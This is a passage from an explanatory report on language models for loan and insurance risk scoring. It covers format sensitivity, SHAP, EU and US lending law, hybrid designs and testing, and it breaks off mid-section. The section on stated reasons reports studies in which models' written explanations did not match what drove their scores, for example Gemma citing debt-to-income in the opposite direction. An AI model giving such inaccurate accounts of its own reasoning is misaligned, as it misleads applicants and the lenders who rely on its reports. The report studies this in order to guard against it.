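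| Change | Jev | Kev-27B | GPT-6 Luna Decisions | GPT-6 Luna | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same request again) | 4.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 1.1 |
| Answers in reverse order | 5.9 | 5.9 | 22.7 | 13.7 | 13.6 |
| Answers renamed A, B | 6.4 | 4.9 | 7.6 | 18.2 | 25.5 |
| Columns in reverse order | 17.5 | 15.7 | 19.9 | 23.1 | 15.2 |
| Row as a JSON object | 14.7 | 17.0 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 17.4 |
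| At least one of six table rewrites | 33.8 | 32.2 | 39.6 | 42.8 | 31.8 |

For each model, about a third of the row decisions changed under at least one rewrite of the table. GPT-6 Luna's figures are partly due to chance, because it ran with a setting that adds randomness to its answers.

Sending a request twice is a poor test of consistency. GPT-6 Luna Decisions made exactly the same decisions when given the same requests twice, but reversing the order of the answers changed 23% of its row classifications, nearly always to the answer that now came first. Even among classifications it gave a probability of at least 0.8, 14% changed. Jev, Clef and Kev-27B were much less sensitive to the order and names of the answers. For Clef, this is partly because the code released with it sorts the answers before the model reads them.

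No model handled changes to the table well. Qwen3.8-27B changed 15.2% of its decisions when the researchers reversed the column order but kept every name with its value, a harmless change in the export format. It changed only 12.2% when they attached column names to the wrong values, a serious data error.

These flips barely change average accuracy. Reversing the order of the answers moved GPT-6 Luna Decisions' macro-F1 from 61.2 to 60.1, and reversing the columns moved Jev's from 52.1 to 52.8. The flips fall mostly on borderline cases, where the old decision and the new one are about equally likely to be right. If 170 of 1,000 decisions flip, with 85 becoming right and 85 becoming wrong, accuracy stays the same, but 170 people get a different decision.

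Fitted models are also partly arbitrary, because refitting one on a different sample of past loans can reverse borderline decisions. Between refits, however, the model applies the same rule to every file, and column order has no effect if the program finds each column by name.

### One applicant near the threshold

A decision flips when a rewrite shifts the probabilities by more than the gap between the two most likely answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap on the log scale,

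$$m=\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

where p₁ is the probability of the chosen answer and p₂ that of the runner-up. A small random shift, about equally large for every case, predicted the decision models' flip rates well. Among the quarter of rows with the highest confidence, only 0.9% to 3.1% of the decision models' classifications changed under any table rewrite. Among the quarter with the lowest, 77% to 81% did.

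For a lender, confidence in this sense is the wrong thing to look at. Picking the likelier answer amounts to a 50% threshold, but a lender with a 10% threshold needs to know how far a score is from 10%. If rewrites shift the log-odds of default by a random amount with standard deviation σ, the chance that an applicant with score r ends up on the other side of a threshold t is

$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\left|\ln\frac{r}{1-r}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}\right|}{\sigma}\right)$$

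where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose σ is 0.5. An applicant scored at 4% has a 2.5% chance of crossing the threshold, and one scored at 9% has a 41% chance. The second applicant's result is close to a coin toss, although the model puts the probability of repayment at 91% and so looks confident.

Tests that check only the chosen answer can miss such shifts. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value. Jev chose the certain outcome in 97% of responses, and describing the outcomes as losses instead of gains hardly changed its choice. But with the loss wording, the probability it gave to the gamble rose by 34 percentage points on average. The researchers also asked Jev for a sentence in a shoplifting case after mentioning the sum of two dice. As the sum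 went from 2 to 12, the average sentence rose from 6.3 to 6.8 months.

The order of the answers sometimes affects Jev's choices, though the tests on tables might suggest otherwise. In one of Imperatrice and colleagues' tasks, Jev chose the programme that prevented more harm in 99.6% of responses with one order and 65.6% with the other.

One remedy is to score borderline cases in several formats and combine the answers. When Zhang and colleagues did this for only the least confident quarter of rows, the decision models' macro-F1 improved by 79% to 89% as much as when they did it for every row. Most of that gain came from dropping the original format, a bare list of values, which was the weakest for six of the seven models. A lender should therefore choose a format that puts names next to values, keep it fixed, and rescore only the applicants near its own threshold.

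Repeated scoring cannot find errors that recur every time. Between 11% and 23% of the decision models' row classifications were wrong under the original request and stayed the same under every table rewrite. The models' confidence in these errors was nearly as high as in their stable correct answers.

### When the provider changes the model

A lender can keep its own format fixed, but it does not control changes to a model that runs on a provider's computers. Zhang and colleagues caution that closed services such as Jev and the Decisions API may change between versions. They tested one version of each model, so their results do not show how many decisions an update would reverse.

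Even a small, uniform change in scores matters near a threshold. Suppose a new version raises the log-odds of default by 0.3 for everybody. An applicant whose score was 8% now gets 10.5%, and a lender with a 10% threshold now refuses everyone the old version scored between 7.6% and 10%, though no applicant's risk has changed. Recalibration on finished loans would correct a shift like this, but not a change in how the new version ranks applicants.

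Dated versions, such as the Decisions API snapshot of 6 October 2026 that Zhang and colleagues used, help until the provider retires them. The lender then has to move to a new version and repeat its tests on the provider's timetable. It also can no longer rerun old decisions. If a borrower complains two years later, the lender can produce the stored prompt and score, but it cannot check what the old model would have returned for a different income. With a regression, the lender could still run that check in ten years, because the weights fit on a page and will still work.

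Models with downloadable weights, such as Clef and Kev-27B, remain usable after retirement because users can keep a copy. Users need to keep the surrounding code too, since Clef's results depend on code that sorts the answers. Even then, the same request may not give the same result. On the researchers' own servers, Clef changed 1.6% of its row classifications when a request was repeated.

### Measuring which facts moved a score

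For a logistic regression, the contribution of each fact to the log-odds is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. More complicated models need another method, and the most common one is SHAP. It divides the difference between one applicant's score and the average score among the facts in the file. For fact j, the SHAP value is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

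where F is the set of all facts and v(S) is the average score when the facts in S have the applicant's values and the others have values typical of other applicants. In plain terms, SHAP reveals the applicant's facts one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages over every possible order.

For example, a file might contain two facts, a late payment and a low income. The average score is 8%. With only the late payment known, the score is 14%, with only the low income it is 10%, and with both it is 22%. The late payment adds 6 points if it is added first and 12 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 9. The low income adds 2 or 8 points, so its SHAP value is 5. Together, the two values account for the 14 points between 8% and 22%.

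The method works for any model because it needs only scores, but a language model has to score each partly changed file separately. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) used four random orders of 21 facts and filled in the unknown values from five typical applicants. Explaining one loan this way takes about 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls. With prompts of 1,000 tokens, this would cost about two cents at Jev's price and $2.20 at $5 per million tokens.

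### Stated reasons and measured effects

AlMarri and colleagues used loans from Lending Club, the US lender in the JevRisk tests. They fitted LightGBM to about 317,000 loans and tested three small open language models without giving them any labelled cases. LightGBM had an AUC of 0.73, Gemma 2 9B 0.67, Llama 3.1 8B 0.65 and Qwen 2.5 7B 0.61. The language models scored lower even though the data included Lending Club's own risk grade for each loan.

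The researchers computed SHAP values for a sample of 250 loans. The table shows how much some of the facts influenced each model's predicted probability of repayment.

| Fact | LightGBM | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk sub-grade (A1 to G5) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Risk grade (A to G) | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Interest rate | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
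| Loan term | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 0.018 | 0.044 | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.006 |

All the models relied on the lender's risk rating. LightGBM mostly used the sub-grade, while the language models mostly used the coarser grade, but this difference is minor because the sub-grade contains the grade. More importantly, the language models barely used the loan's length (36 or 60 months), which was one of LightGBM's strongest predictors.

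A higher interest rate lowered the predicted chance of repayment in the language models but raised it in LightGBM. The language models' result looks more sensible, since lenders charge risky borrowers more. But the rate and the sub-grade carry much of the same information, and SHAP divides their joint effect between them, so the sign for either one can be misleading. A lender that took its reasons from LightGBM's SHAP values might tell an applicant that the interest rate was too low.

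AlMarri and colleagues gave the language models the name of each fact and asked whether it would affect the application positively, negatively or not at all. All three answered that a high debt-to-income ratio counts against the borrower. The SHAP values matched this answer for Llama and Qwen, but for Gemma, high ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment.

This is a real mismatch, but the evidence is thin. The paper discusses only two facts in detail, and on the other one, the sub-grade, all three models' accounts matched their SHAP values. The question was also about loans in general, not a particular applicant. The models did explain each loan, but the paper reports no systematic check of those explanations. The models also date from 2024.

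A more general reason for caution is that the prompt asked for the probability first and the explanation second. The model wrote the explanation after it had produced the number, so the explanation could not have influenced the number. A lender that wants to know what moved a score should change the facts in the file and score it again. Decision models write no reasons, so this is the only way to find out what moved their scores.

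### European law

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. A company may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, and the person can usually demand human review. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to banks. The Court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it in deciding whether to lend. A bank therefore cannot avoid the rule by having a clerk approve whatever the score suggests. The ruling applies equally to language models and regressions.

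The Court's February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria is harder for language models to satisfy. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not.

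A language model's written reasons do not meet this standard on their own, because they may not describe what produced the score. A lender can instead test the effect of an applicant's income by changing it and scoring the file again. This works well for a regression. But if reversing the order of the columns also changes a language model's score, the lender cannot honestly say that a higher income would have made the difference.

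The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, treats systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, or assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The high-risk list makes an exception for detecting financial fraud and does not include motor insurance. Companies that provide or use high-risk systems have duties on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists credit scoring among the uses that the delay covers.

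The duties depend on what a system is for, so they apply to a boosted tree as well as to a language model. But they favour models already in use. A system in use before December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank can therefore stay outside the rules if it keeps its old scoring model unchanged, but not if it switches to a language model in 2028. The robustness duty will also be hard to meet for a model that changes a third of its decisions when somebody rearranges the table.

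### US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives US applicants the right to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender must state the principal reasons and cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

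These rules allow a lender to use a language model but make it risky to copy the model's explanation into the notice. If a lender had used Gemma and blamed a refusal on a high debt-to-income ratio, the notice could have been false, because high ratios tended to raise Gemma's estimate of repayment. SHAP values are a better source for the notice, but someone has to check that they make sense as reasons.

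The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three US bank regulators issued together in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic (able to act on its own), so it leaves out most language models. It recommends validating the models it covers (normally before first use), comparing their predictions with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor them. The same principles apply to models that a bank buys, even if the seller withholds the code and data. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it sets no enforceable standards.

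A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves the controls to each bank's risk management. The guidance therefore gives detailed advice on validating a regression for consumer loans, but none on validating a language model that does the same job. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version from the OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdrew that agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and announced a plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

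In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) closed part of the gap by introducing a framework for the agency's bank examiners, named after the US government's new term for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and covers credit decisions. It ties the strength of controls to the harm a failure could do, not to how advanced the technology is. By that standard, a language model that decides loans would need stronger controls than one that drafts internal memos. However, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

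A bank could argue that the April guidance covers decision models or that it does not, because they usually start as language models, which are generative, but return only probabilities. Validating them under that guidance would be prudent anyway, because a bank can compare their scores with actual defaults, as it does for a regression.

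## How should a hybrid system divide the work?

A language model can read text that a regression can't, such as a letter, but its score may change when the columns of a file are reordered. A regression gives the same file the same score every time, so a hybrid system uses each for part of the work. The language model can prepare inputs for the fitted model, or it can act on the finished score by passing uncertain cases on, adjusting the number or explaining it. Most of the good evidence is about preparing inputs.

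### Turning text into variables

Texas police officers write a short account of each crash. It may include facts that the official form has no field for or that officers record inconsistently on the form, such as a driver falling asleep or a car losing a wheel. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) used the decision model Jev to turn 195,857 of these accounts into columns of data. They wrote 27 questions, each with a fixed set of answers. Some ask whether the account mentions something, such as a medical episode, and others ask for details, such as the type of episode. Software discards the details if Jev's answer to the main question is no. Without this rule, 4% of the accounts in which Jev found no medical episode would still have been assigned a type of episode.

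The job cost $30, and coding all 5 million accounts from 2017 to 2025 would cost about $774. The questions make up about 94% of each request. Adding one more question takes 122 tokens, which is more than the 89 tokens in the full text of a typical account.

Human readers then answered the same questions for a sample of accounts, giving 2,416 clear judgments. The table shows eight of the 16 main variables, and the last row gives the result for all 16.

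| The account mentions | Share of accounts | Precision | Recall | Flagged accounts that staff must read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 1.3% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Drugs | 0.4% | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Alcohol | 3.0% | 0.88 | 1.00 | 5% |
| A medical episode | 0.9% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 14% |
| A vehicle defect | 3.9% | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0% |
| Wrong-way driving | 1.0% | 0.42 | 0.68 | 72% |
| An intentional act | 0.2% | 0.33 | 1.00 | 68% |
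| An unbelted occupant | 0.2% | 0.29 | 1.00 | 64% |
| All 16 variables | 2.7% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1% |

The last column is the human-review budget. Staff accept the flagged accounts with the highest probabilities unread and read the rest. The budget is the smallest share of flagged accounts they must read for at least 90% of the accepted ones to be correctly flagged. Rafe and Das defined it over flagged accounts because an accuracy target over all accounts is useless for rare facts. A model that never flagged an account would be right about almost all of them, so it would seem to need no review.

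The budget covers only false alarms. Jev missed nearly half of the vehicle defects, and staff who read only flagged accounts will never see those. Lowering the threshold did not help. The information was in the text, because two ordinary language models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, between them did much better on three of Jev's four weakest variables, including an F1 of 0.99 on vehicle defects. Rafe and Das estimate that a mid-priced language model would cost about 52 times as much as Jev, so it makes sense to use Jev for most variables and a stronger model for those on which it fails. An organisation can find out which those are only by checking each variable.

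That check needs human readers. When Rafe and Das compared Jev's drug variable with the official database, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was only 0.48, because the database often omits drugs that the officer's account mentions. Agreement with human readers was 0.96. Each reader took about 3.4 hours to judge the sample.

Insurers could divide the work in the same way. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) describes a language model that fills in fields such as injury type and treatment status, which a pricing model then uses alongside the application form. Text embeddings, like those in the French motor insurance tests, can keep more of a document than a short list of fields does, but nobody can check an embedding column against the document.

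### Proposing new columns

A language model can also suggest combinations of existing columns, such as debt divided by income. *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science* (2023) introduced CAAFE, a program that gives the model a description of the table, asks it for Python code that computes a new column, and uses cross-validation to check whether the column helps. According to *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), CAAFE raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.82 across 14 tables.

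*Large Language Models Can Automatically Engineer Features for Few-Shot Tabular Learning* (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) introduces FeatLLM, which instead has the language model write rules and gives the results to a simple model such as a linear regression. With few labelled rows, FeatLLM outperformed TabLLM and another method by about 10% on average. Both systems use the language model once, before any new case arrives, so scoring a million applicants needs no further calls to it, and the formatting of an applicant's file cannot change the score.

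Later tests were less favourable. *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data* (Küken, Purucker and Hutter, 2024) tested language models on 27 tables they showed no sign of having memorised. The models could choose among 21 operations for building new columns, and LightGBM made the predictions. GPT-4o mini chose simple multiplication 32% of the time. Columns from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash lowered LightGBM's average performance, while OpenFE, a search program that uses no language model, improved it on 21 of the 27 tables.

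Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LATTEArena*, found that the gains shrink as the test gets harder. They tested 22 language-model methods, with GPT-4o as the default model. The method with the largest gain on the validation data used to choose the columns improved accuracy there by 3.55 percentage points, but by only 0.73 points on new test data. When the columns were added to AutoGluon, a program that combines many kinds of fitted model, accuracy fell by 0.32 points. Only seven of the 22 methods improved AutoGluon on the classification tables, by at most 0.13 points. Autofeat, an older program without a language model, gained 0.31 points but took about ten times as long as most of them.

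On a table of poker hands, new columns that combined existing ones raised a random forest's accuracy by up to 26 points but AutoGluon's by at most 0.2. AutoGluon could evidently find those combinations without help, so an organisation that already uses a strong fitted model should expect little from this method. *How Usable is Automated Feature Engineering for Tabular Data?* (2025) also judged CAAFE too expensive to be usable. The language models in these tests are old, and newer ones probably propose better columns. The gap between validation and test results, though, comes from choosing the best of many attempts. If a program tries 50 sets of useless new columns, and chance moves each one's validation accuracy up or down by about one point, the best set will appear to gain about two points.

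### Starting assumptions for a small dataset

A Bayesian regression starts with a guess for each weight, called a prior, and moves it towards the data. For a single weight, with the column scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the result is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{m/\tau^2+n\,b/\sigma^2}{1/\tau^2+n/\sigma^2}$$

where m is the guess, τ is its uncertainty, b is the estimate from n labelled rows and σ is the noise in the outcome. Suppose a language model guesses 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.3, the data suggest 0.1 and σ is 1. With 20 rows the regression uses 0.24, and with 500 rows it uses 0.11. A good guess therefore helps most when data are scarce, and a bad one does the most harm then.

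*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) tested this on 18 public prediction problems selected by a fixed rule. It compared the language model's guesses with the best standard prior, which starts every weight at zero. With 20 training rows, the guesses reduced the error by 1.7% to 7.4% on six problems, made little difference on eight, and raised the error by 8.8% to 57% on four. The guesses came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, so a stronger model might do better.

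Zou and Liu also used New York house sales from May and June 2026, which the model could not have seen in training. The error was 5.8% lower with 20 rows and 2.2% lower with 50, but the advantage was gone by 100. The useful information came from the column names. When Zou and Liu hid them, Claude Opus 4.7 guessed zero for every weight.

Asking a language model the same question again does not produce a better guess. Errors had correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded prompts and models from two companies, and averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. Much of the shared error arises because the models estimate each column's effect separately. For example, houses with more rooms cost more, and so do larger houses, but the regression coefficient for rooms should measure the effect of an extra room in a house of the same size. If the guesses for rooms and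 size both reflect the separate effects, the regression counts size twice.

The models' stated uncertainty was also unreliable, like their ranges for other quantities. Their 95% intervals contained between 10% and 100% of the true weights, depending on the problem. A sensible safeguard is to use the labelled rows to decide how much to trust the guesses. In a test with random true weights, setting τ from the data cut the harm to about a quarter. Mixing the language model's prior with a standard one, in proportion to how well each fitted the rows, kept the error within 7.5% of the better prior's error in all 40 external comparisons.

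Most of these problems involve predicting an amount, and every row helps with that. Defaults are rare, so a lender's regression would depend on the guesses for much longer, whether they are good or bad.

### Letting an agent build the model

A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, can clean the data, fit and tune several kinds of model, and fit a recalibration curve. Because the scores still come from a fitted model, they are as stable and cheap to produce as those from a model that a statistician built.

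Tuning has become the least valuable part of this work because TabPFN-3.5 with default settings already beats tuned tree models on all but the largest or grouped tables. An agent's advantage therefore has to come from decisions about the data, importantly which columns the lender would have when it decides on a loan. Tiwari (2026), in *CredWise*, fitted XGBoost to 1.1 million Lending Club loans and removed the amount of each borrower's last payment, which is known only after the loan begins. An agent that keeps whatever scores best on validation data would keep that column, and the model would fail on new applicants.

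Agents can also choose the right formula and still misjudge their own results, as they did in the CausalDS tests, where most of their 95% intervals missed the true value. The agents were estimating the size of effects, not risk scores, but their errors are a good reason for a person to keep a final set of outcomes that the agent never sees.

### Sending uncertain cases onward

In a cascade, a cheap model handles every case and passes the ones it is unsure about to a stronger model or a person. If the cheap model costs c₁ per case, the stronger one costs c₂ and the cheap model passes on a share e, the average cost is

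$$c=c_1+e\,c_2$$

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade on a different kind of task, deciding which of two written answers is better. Jev judged each pair in both orders and sent the uncertain ones to GPT-6 Astra, which cost 277 times as much per judgment. On 1,610 new pairs, Jev sent 31% to GPT-6 Astra. The cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much. Its share of the cost was higher than its share of the pairs, presumably because the difficult pairs were also more expensive to judge.

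The savings depend on how hard the cases are. On two new sets of questions, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly but sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, so it saved only a quarter of the cost. It needed about 100 labelled pairs from each set to choose the threshold. Jev's confidence also separated its errors from its correct answers less well when the wrong answer was the more elaborately written one, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.84 when the two answers had similar styles. A lender that reads applicants' letters may have the same problem, because some letters will probably be elaborate.

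Passing uncertain cases to a stronger model works when the text contains the answer and the first model misread it. A stronger model can tell whether a letter mentions a job loss, but no model or person can tell whether a borrower with a 9% risk of default will repay. Passing borderline risk scores to another model therefore makes little sense unless that model has more information. A lender should send letters with uncertain readings to the stronger model and ask applicants with borderline scores for new information, such as a recent payslip.

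### Formulas and expert judgment

The question of whether an expert should revise a formula's result is much older than language models. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 comparisons and found almost none in which expert judgment beat a formula. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies on health and behaviour. Formulas were clearly better in 63, experts in 8, and the two were about even in the other 65.

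*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) argues that experts are good at choosing and coding the relevant facts but bad at combining them, so even a formula that gives every fact the same weight often beats them. In one of its examples, a 1972 study by Einhorn, doctors rated nine features of tissue samples from patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the nine separate ratings did.

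Meehl acknowledged that people should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. But people find too many such exceptions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts who could overrule a formula made more wrong changes than right ones.

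No published test seems to have compared a fitted model's risk scores with outcomes both before and after a language model revised them. The nearest evidence is mixed. Language models, like Dawes's experts, often combine facts badly. GPT-5 in the hospital tests and GPT-4o in the credit-rating tests both did worse when they received columns of numbers along with the text. But JevRisk ranked loan applicants better than a plain count of their warning signs, the kind of formula Dawes recommended. Jev had an advantage in that comparison because it also received the applicants' occupations and the figures behind each warning sign.

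Until someone runs the direct test, a cautious design would have the language model report unusual information that might make the statistical score wrong, such as a letter saying the applicant is about to move abroad. A person would then decide whether to change the score. If the lender stores both the original and revised scores, it can check later which was more accurate.

### Putting the score into words

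A fitted model's score can be broken down into numbers showing how much each fact contributed, but many applicants and loan officers would prefer an explanation in sentences. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic regression and XGBoost to 39,239 Lending Club loans and computed these contributions for each score. They then gave three language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, a loan and a ranked list of the most important facts. The models almost always reproduced the list correctly. When they had to work out the important facts without the list, their answers agreed poorly with the computed contributions. Worked examples in the prompt helped with the regression but not consistently with XGBoost. A language model can therefore describe an explanation that the lender has computed, but it can't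 replace the computation, and it can't reliably explain its own scores either.

A language model can still make mistakes when it describes a statistical model's result. In *Communicating Credit Risk with Large Language Models* (Zandi, Kostesku and colleagues, 2026), language models explained mortgage risk scores. They reliably named the influential facts but were less reliable about whether each one had raised or lowered the risk. An applicant who is told the wrong direction may try to fix the wrong thing, and a US lender has to give accurate reasons for refusing a loan. It is safer for ordinary code to write each fact and its direction, and for the language model only to join them into readable sentences.

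Words for the risk itself need the same treatment. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, showed nine language models 100 simulated predictions for an event and asked them to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They also asked how certain the prediction was. The models usually gave the same phrase when asked again, but they often gave a higher probability a weaker phrase than a lower one. They did considerably worse on the certainty of the prediction than on its likelihood. The subject, such as cancer or a restaurant recommendation, also affected the choice. Giving the models the exact figures reduced this effect but did not correct their choice of words. Most of the models were small, but the nine included GPT-5.4. A lender can avoid the problem by using a fixed table in which, for example, "moderate risk"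 always means 5% to 10%, and by printing the number next to the phrase.

### A loan file with 20 numbers and a letter

Suppose an applicant sends a lender 20 numeric facts and a letter explaining why they need the money. As in the earlier loan example, the lender earns 100 on repayment and loses 900 on default, so the threshold is 10%.

| Step | What does it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Check the 20 numbers | Ordinary code | 20 columns |
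| Read the letter | A decision model with a fixed question | The probability that the letter reports a job loss |
| Correct that probability | A curve fitted to letters that people have read | A yes or no, or "send to a person" |
| Combine all 21 facts | A regression fitted to past loans | A raw risk score |
| Recalibrate | A curve fitted to recent finished loans | A probability of default |
| Decide | Code with a 10% threshold | Approve or refuse |
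| Explain | The regression's contributions, then a language model | A list of reasons, then a letter |

Recalibration appears twice because the two corrections need different labels. A person can read and label a letter today, so the lender can correct the extraction step before any loan has finished. The other correction needs loan outcomes, which may take years to observe.

Tiwari's results illustrate the later correction. He had given defaults extra weight when fitting XGBoost, which inflated its scores. On 56,311 loans from 2018, a curve fitted without those loans' outcomes cut the ECE from 0.286 to 0.059 and the Brier score from 0.216 to 0.127. Since 15.75% of the borrowers defaulted, forecasting that rate for every borrower would have given a Brier score of 0.133. The raw scores were worse than this constant forecast, and the corrected ones were slightly better. Some error remained,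 perhaps because the default rate had been 23% the year before.

An extraction error affects the decision through the weight on the job-loss column. Suppose an applicant's risk, based on the 20 numbers, is 6% without a job loss, and a job loss adds 0.9 to the log-odds, which raises the risk to 13.6%. If the extraction misses the job loss, the lender approves the loan expecting to gain 40, but the true expected result is a loss of 36. If the extraction adds a job loss that the letter doesn't mention, the lender refuses a good borrower and forgoes an expected gain of 40.

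The same errors also change what the column means. If only 29% of the flagged letters really report a job loss, as with Jev's flags for unbelted occupants, the average risk of similar applicants with a flag is

$$0.29\times 13.6\%+0.71\times 6\%=8.2\%$$

and the lender should approve them. A regression that learned its weight from letters that people had coded correctly would score them all at 13.6% and refuse them. A regression that learned from the decision model's own flags would come close to 8.2%. The lender should therefore run its old letters through the same model, with the same question, that will read the new ones, and refit the regression when either changes. Recalibrating the final score would not fully solve the problem, because the same 13.6% may be correct for an applicant who got it from the numbers alone.

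### Should the fitted model always produce the final number?

The best argument for such a rule is that the regression limits how much damage the language model can do. In the loan example, a wrong reading of the letter can move this applicant's risk by at most 7.6 points. In the consistency test by Li and colleagues, Jev's probabilities for opposite questions were off by 0.064 on average, and by more where Jev was unsure. If the lender weights the two risks by the probability of a job loss, an error of 0.064 in that probability moves the applicant's risk by only half a point. If the lender asked Jev for the risk of default directly, an error of the same size would move the risk by 6.4 points, often across the threshold.

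A fixed list of questions leaves out whatever nobody thought to ask. A letter may mention a pending lawsuit, and the system will miss it if the questions cover only job losses. Adding a question about other serious problems and having staff review the positive answers helps, but it gives them more to read.

A more serious objection is that a long document may contain more than any list of fields can hold. In the hospital tests, GPT-5 predicted readmission better from the discharge summary than the best fitted model did from columns. Reducing the summary to a dozen yes/no answers might lose much of that advantage. In such a case, the organisation can ask the language model for its own risk score and let a small regression decide how much it is worth:

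$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b_1\ln\frac{s_1}{1-s_1}+b_2\ln\frac{s_2}{1-s_2}$$

Here s₁ is the fitted model's score and s₂ the language model's. If the language model adds nothing, b₂ will be near zero. Past results are mixed. Averaging Visa's fine-tuned language model with its production model raised recall a good deal, while adding GPT-4o's forecast to XGBoost barely improved predictions of credit ratings. The labelled cases must be ones that neither model trained on, or b₂ may be too high because the language model remembers outcomes it could not have known in advance.

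This weakens the rule, since the language model's own score may count as one of the facts, but the final score still comes from a formula fitted to real outcomes. A new lender with no finished loans cannot fit that formula. It can use a language model's score to rank applicants in the meantime, but it should store each score with the prompt and model version that produced it, because it will need those records to fit the formula later.

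## How can an organisation test a replacement on its own cases?

In 2017 Epic, a large US supplier of hospital software, released a model that predicts sepsis and claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, but a 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling that one-size-fits-all version (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023, *Against Predictive Optimization*). A lender or hospital that relies on published results when considering a language model runs the same risk. It can learn much more by testing the language model and its current model on its own cases, as long as the test could show either one to be better.

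### What to settle before the test

Before anyone sees a result, the organisation should write down the prompt, the file format, the decision threshold and the gain that would justify a switch. It should also use a dated model version, because some model names are aliases whose underlying model changes. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists one that pointed to GPT-5.6 Sol and will point to newer models as they come out, so results from testing the alias may not apply to the model that scores next month's applicants.

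The test cases need outcomes that fall after the language model's training data ends. Even if a model trained in 2026 has never seen the lender's loan book, its training data probably includes news of employers that closed in 2025, which is information that a regression fitted to loans up to 2024 doesn't have. For two-year loans, the lender may have to wait two years for outcomes, but it can begin with an earlier one, such as a missed payment in the first three months.

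Both models should get the same information. If the language model reads applicants' letters and the regression gets only 20 numbers, the language model may do better just because the letters are useful. The test therefore needs a third model, a regression that also receives facts extracted from the letters.

The language model and the regression should get the same labelled cases. A lender with 3,000 finished loans might use the oldest 1,500 to fit the regression and to choose the language model's prompt and examples, the next 500 to recalibrate both, and the latest 1,000 for the test. Nobody should look at those last 1,000 until both models are final.

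Both models need recalibrating, because a score that ranks cases well can still put them on the wrong side of the threshold. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) advises reusing saved scores, so that trying another threshold needs no new calls to the model. A lender that knows what each kind of error costs can calculate its threshold, so it should correct the scores instead of moving the threshold.

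### Net benefit at a 10% threshold

Decision curve analysis, which *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* traces to work by Vickers and colleagues in 2006, measures the value of the decisions that a model leads to. At a threshold t, the net benefit is

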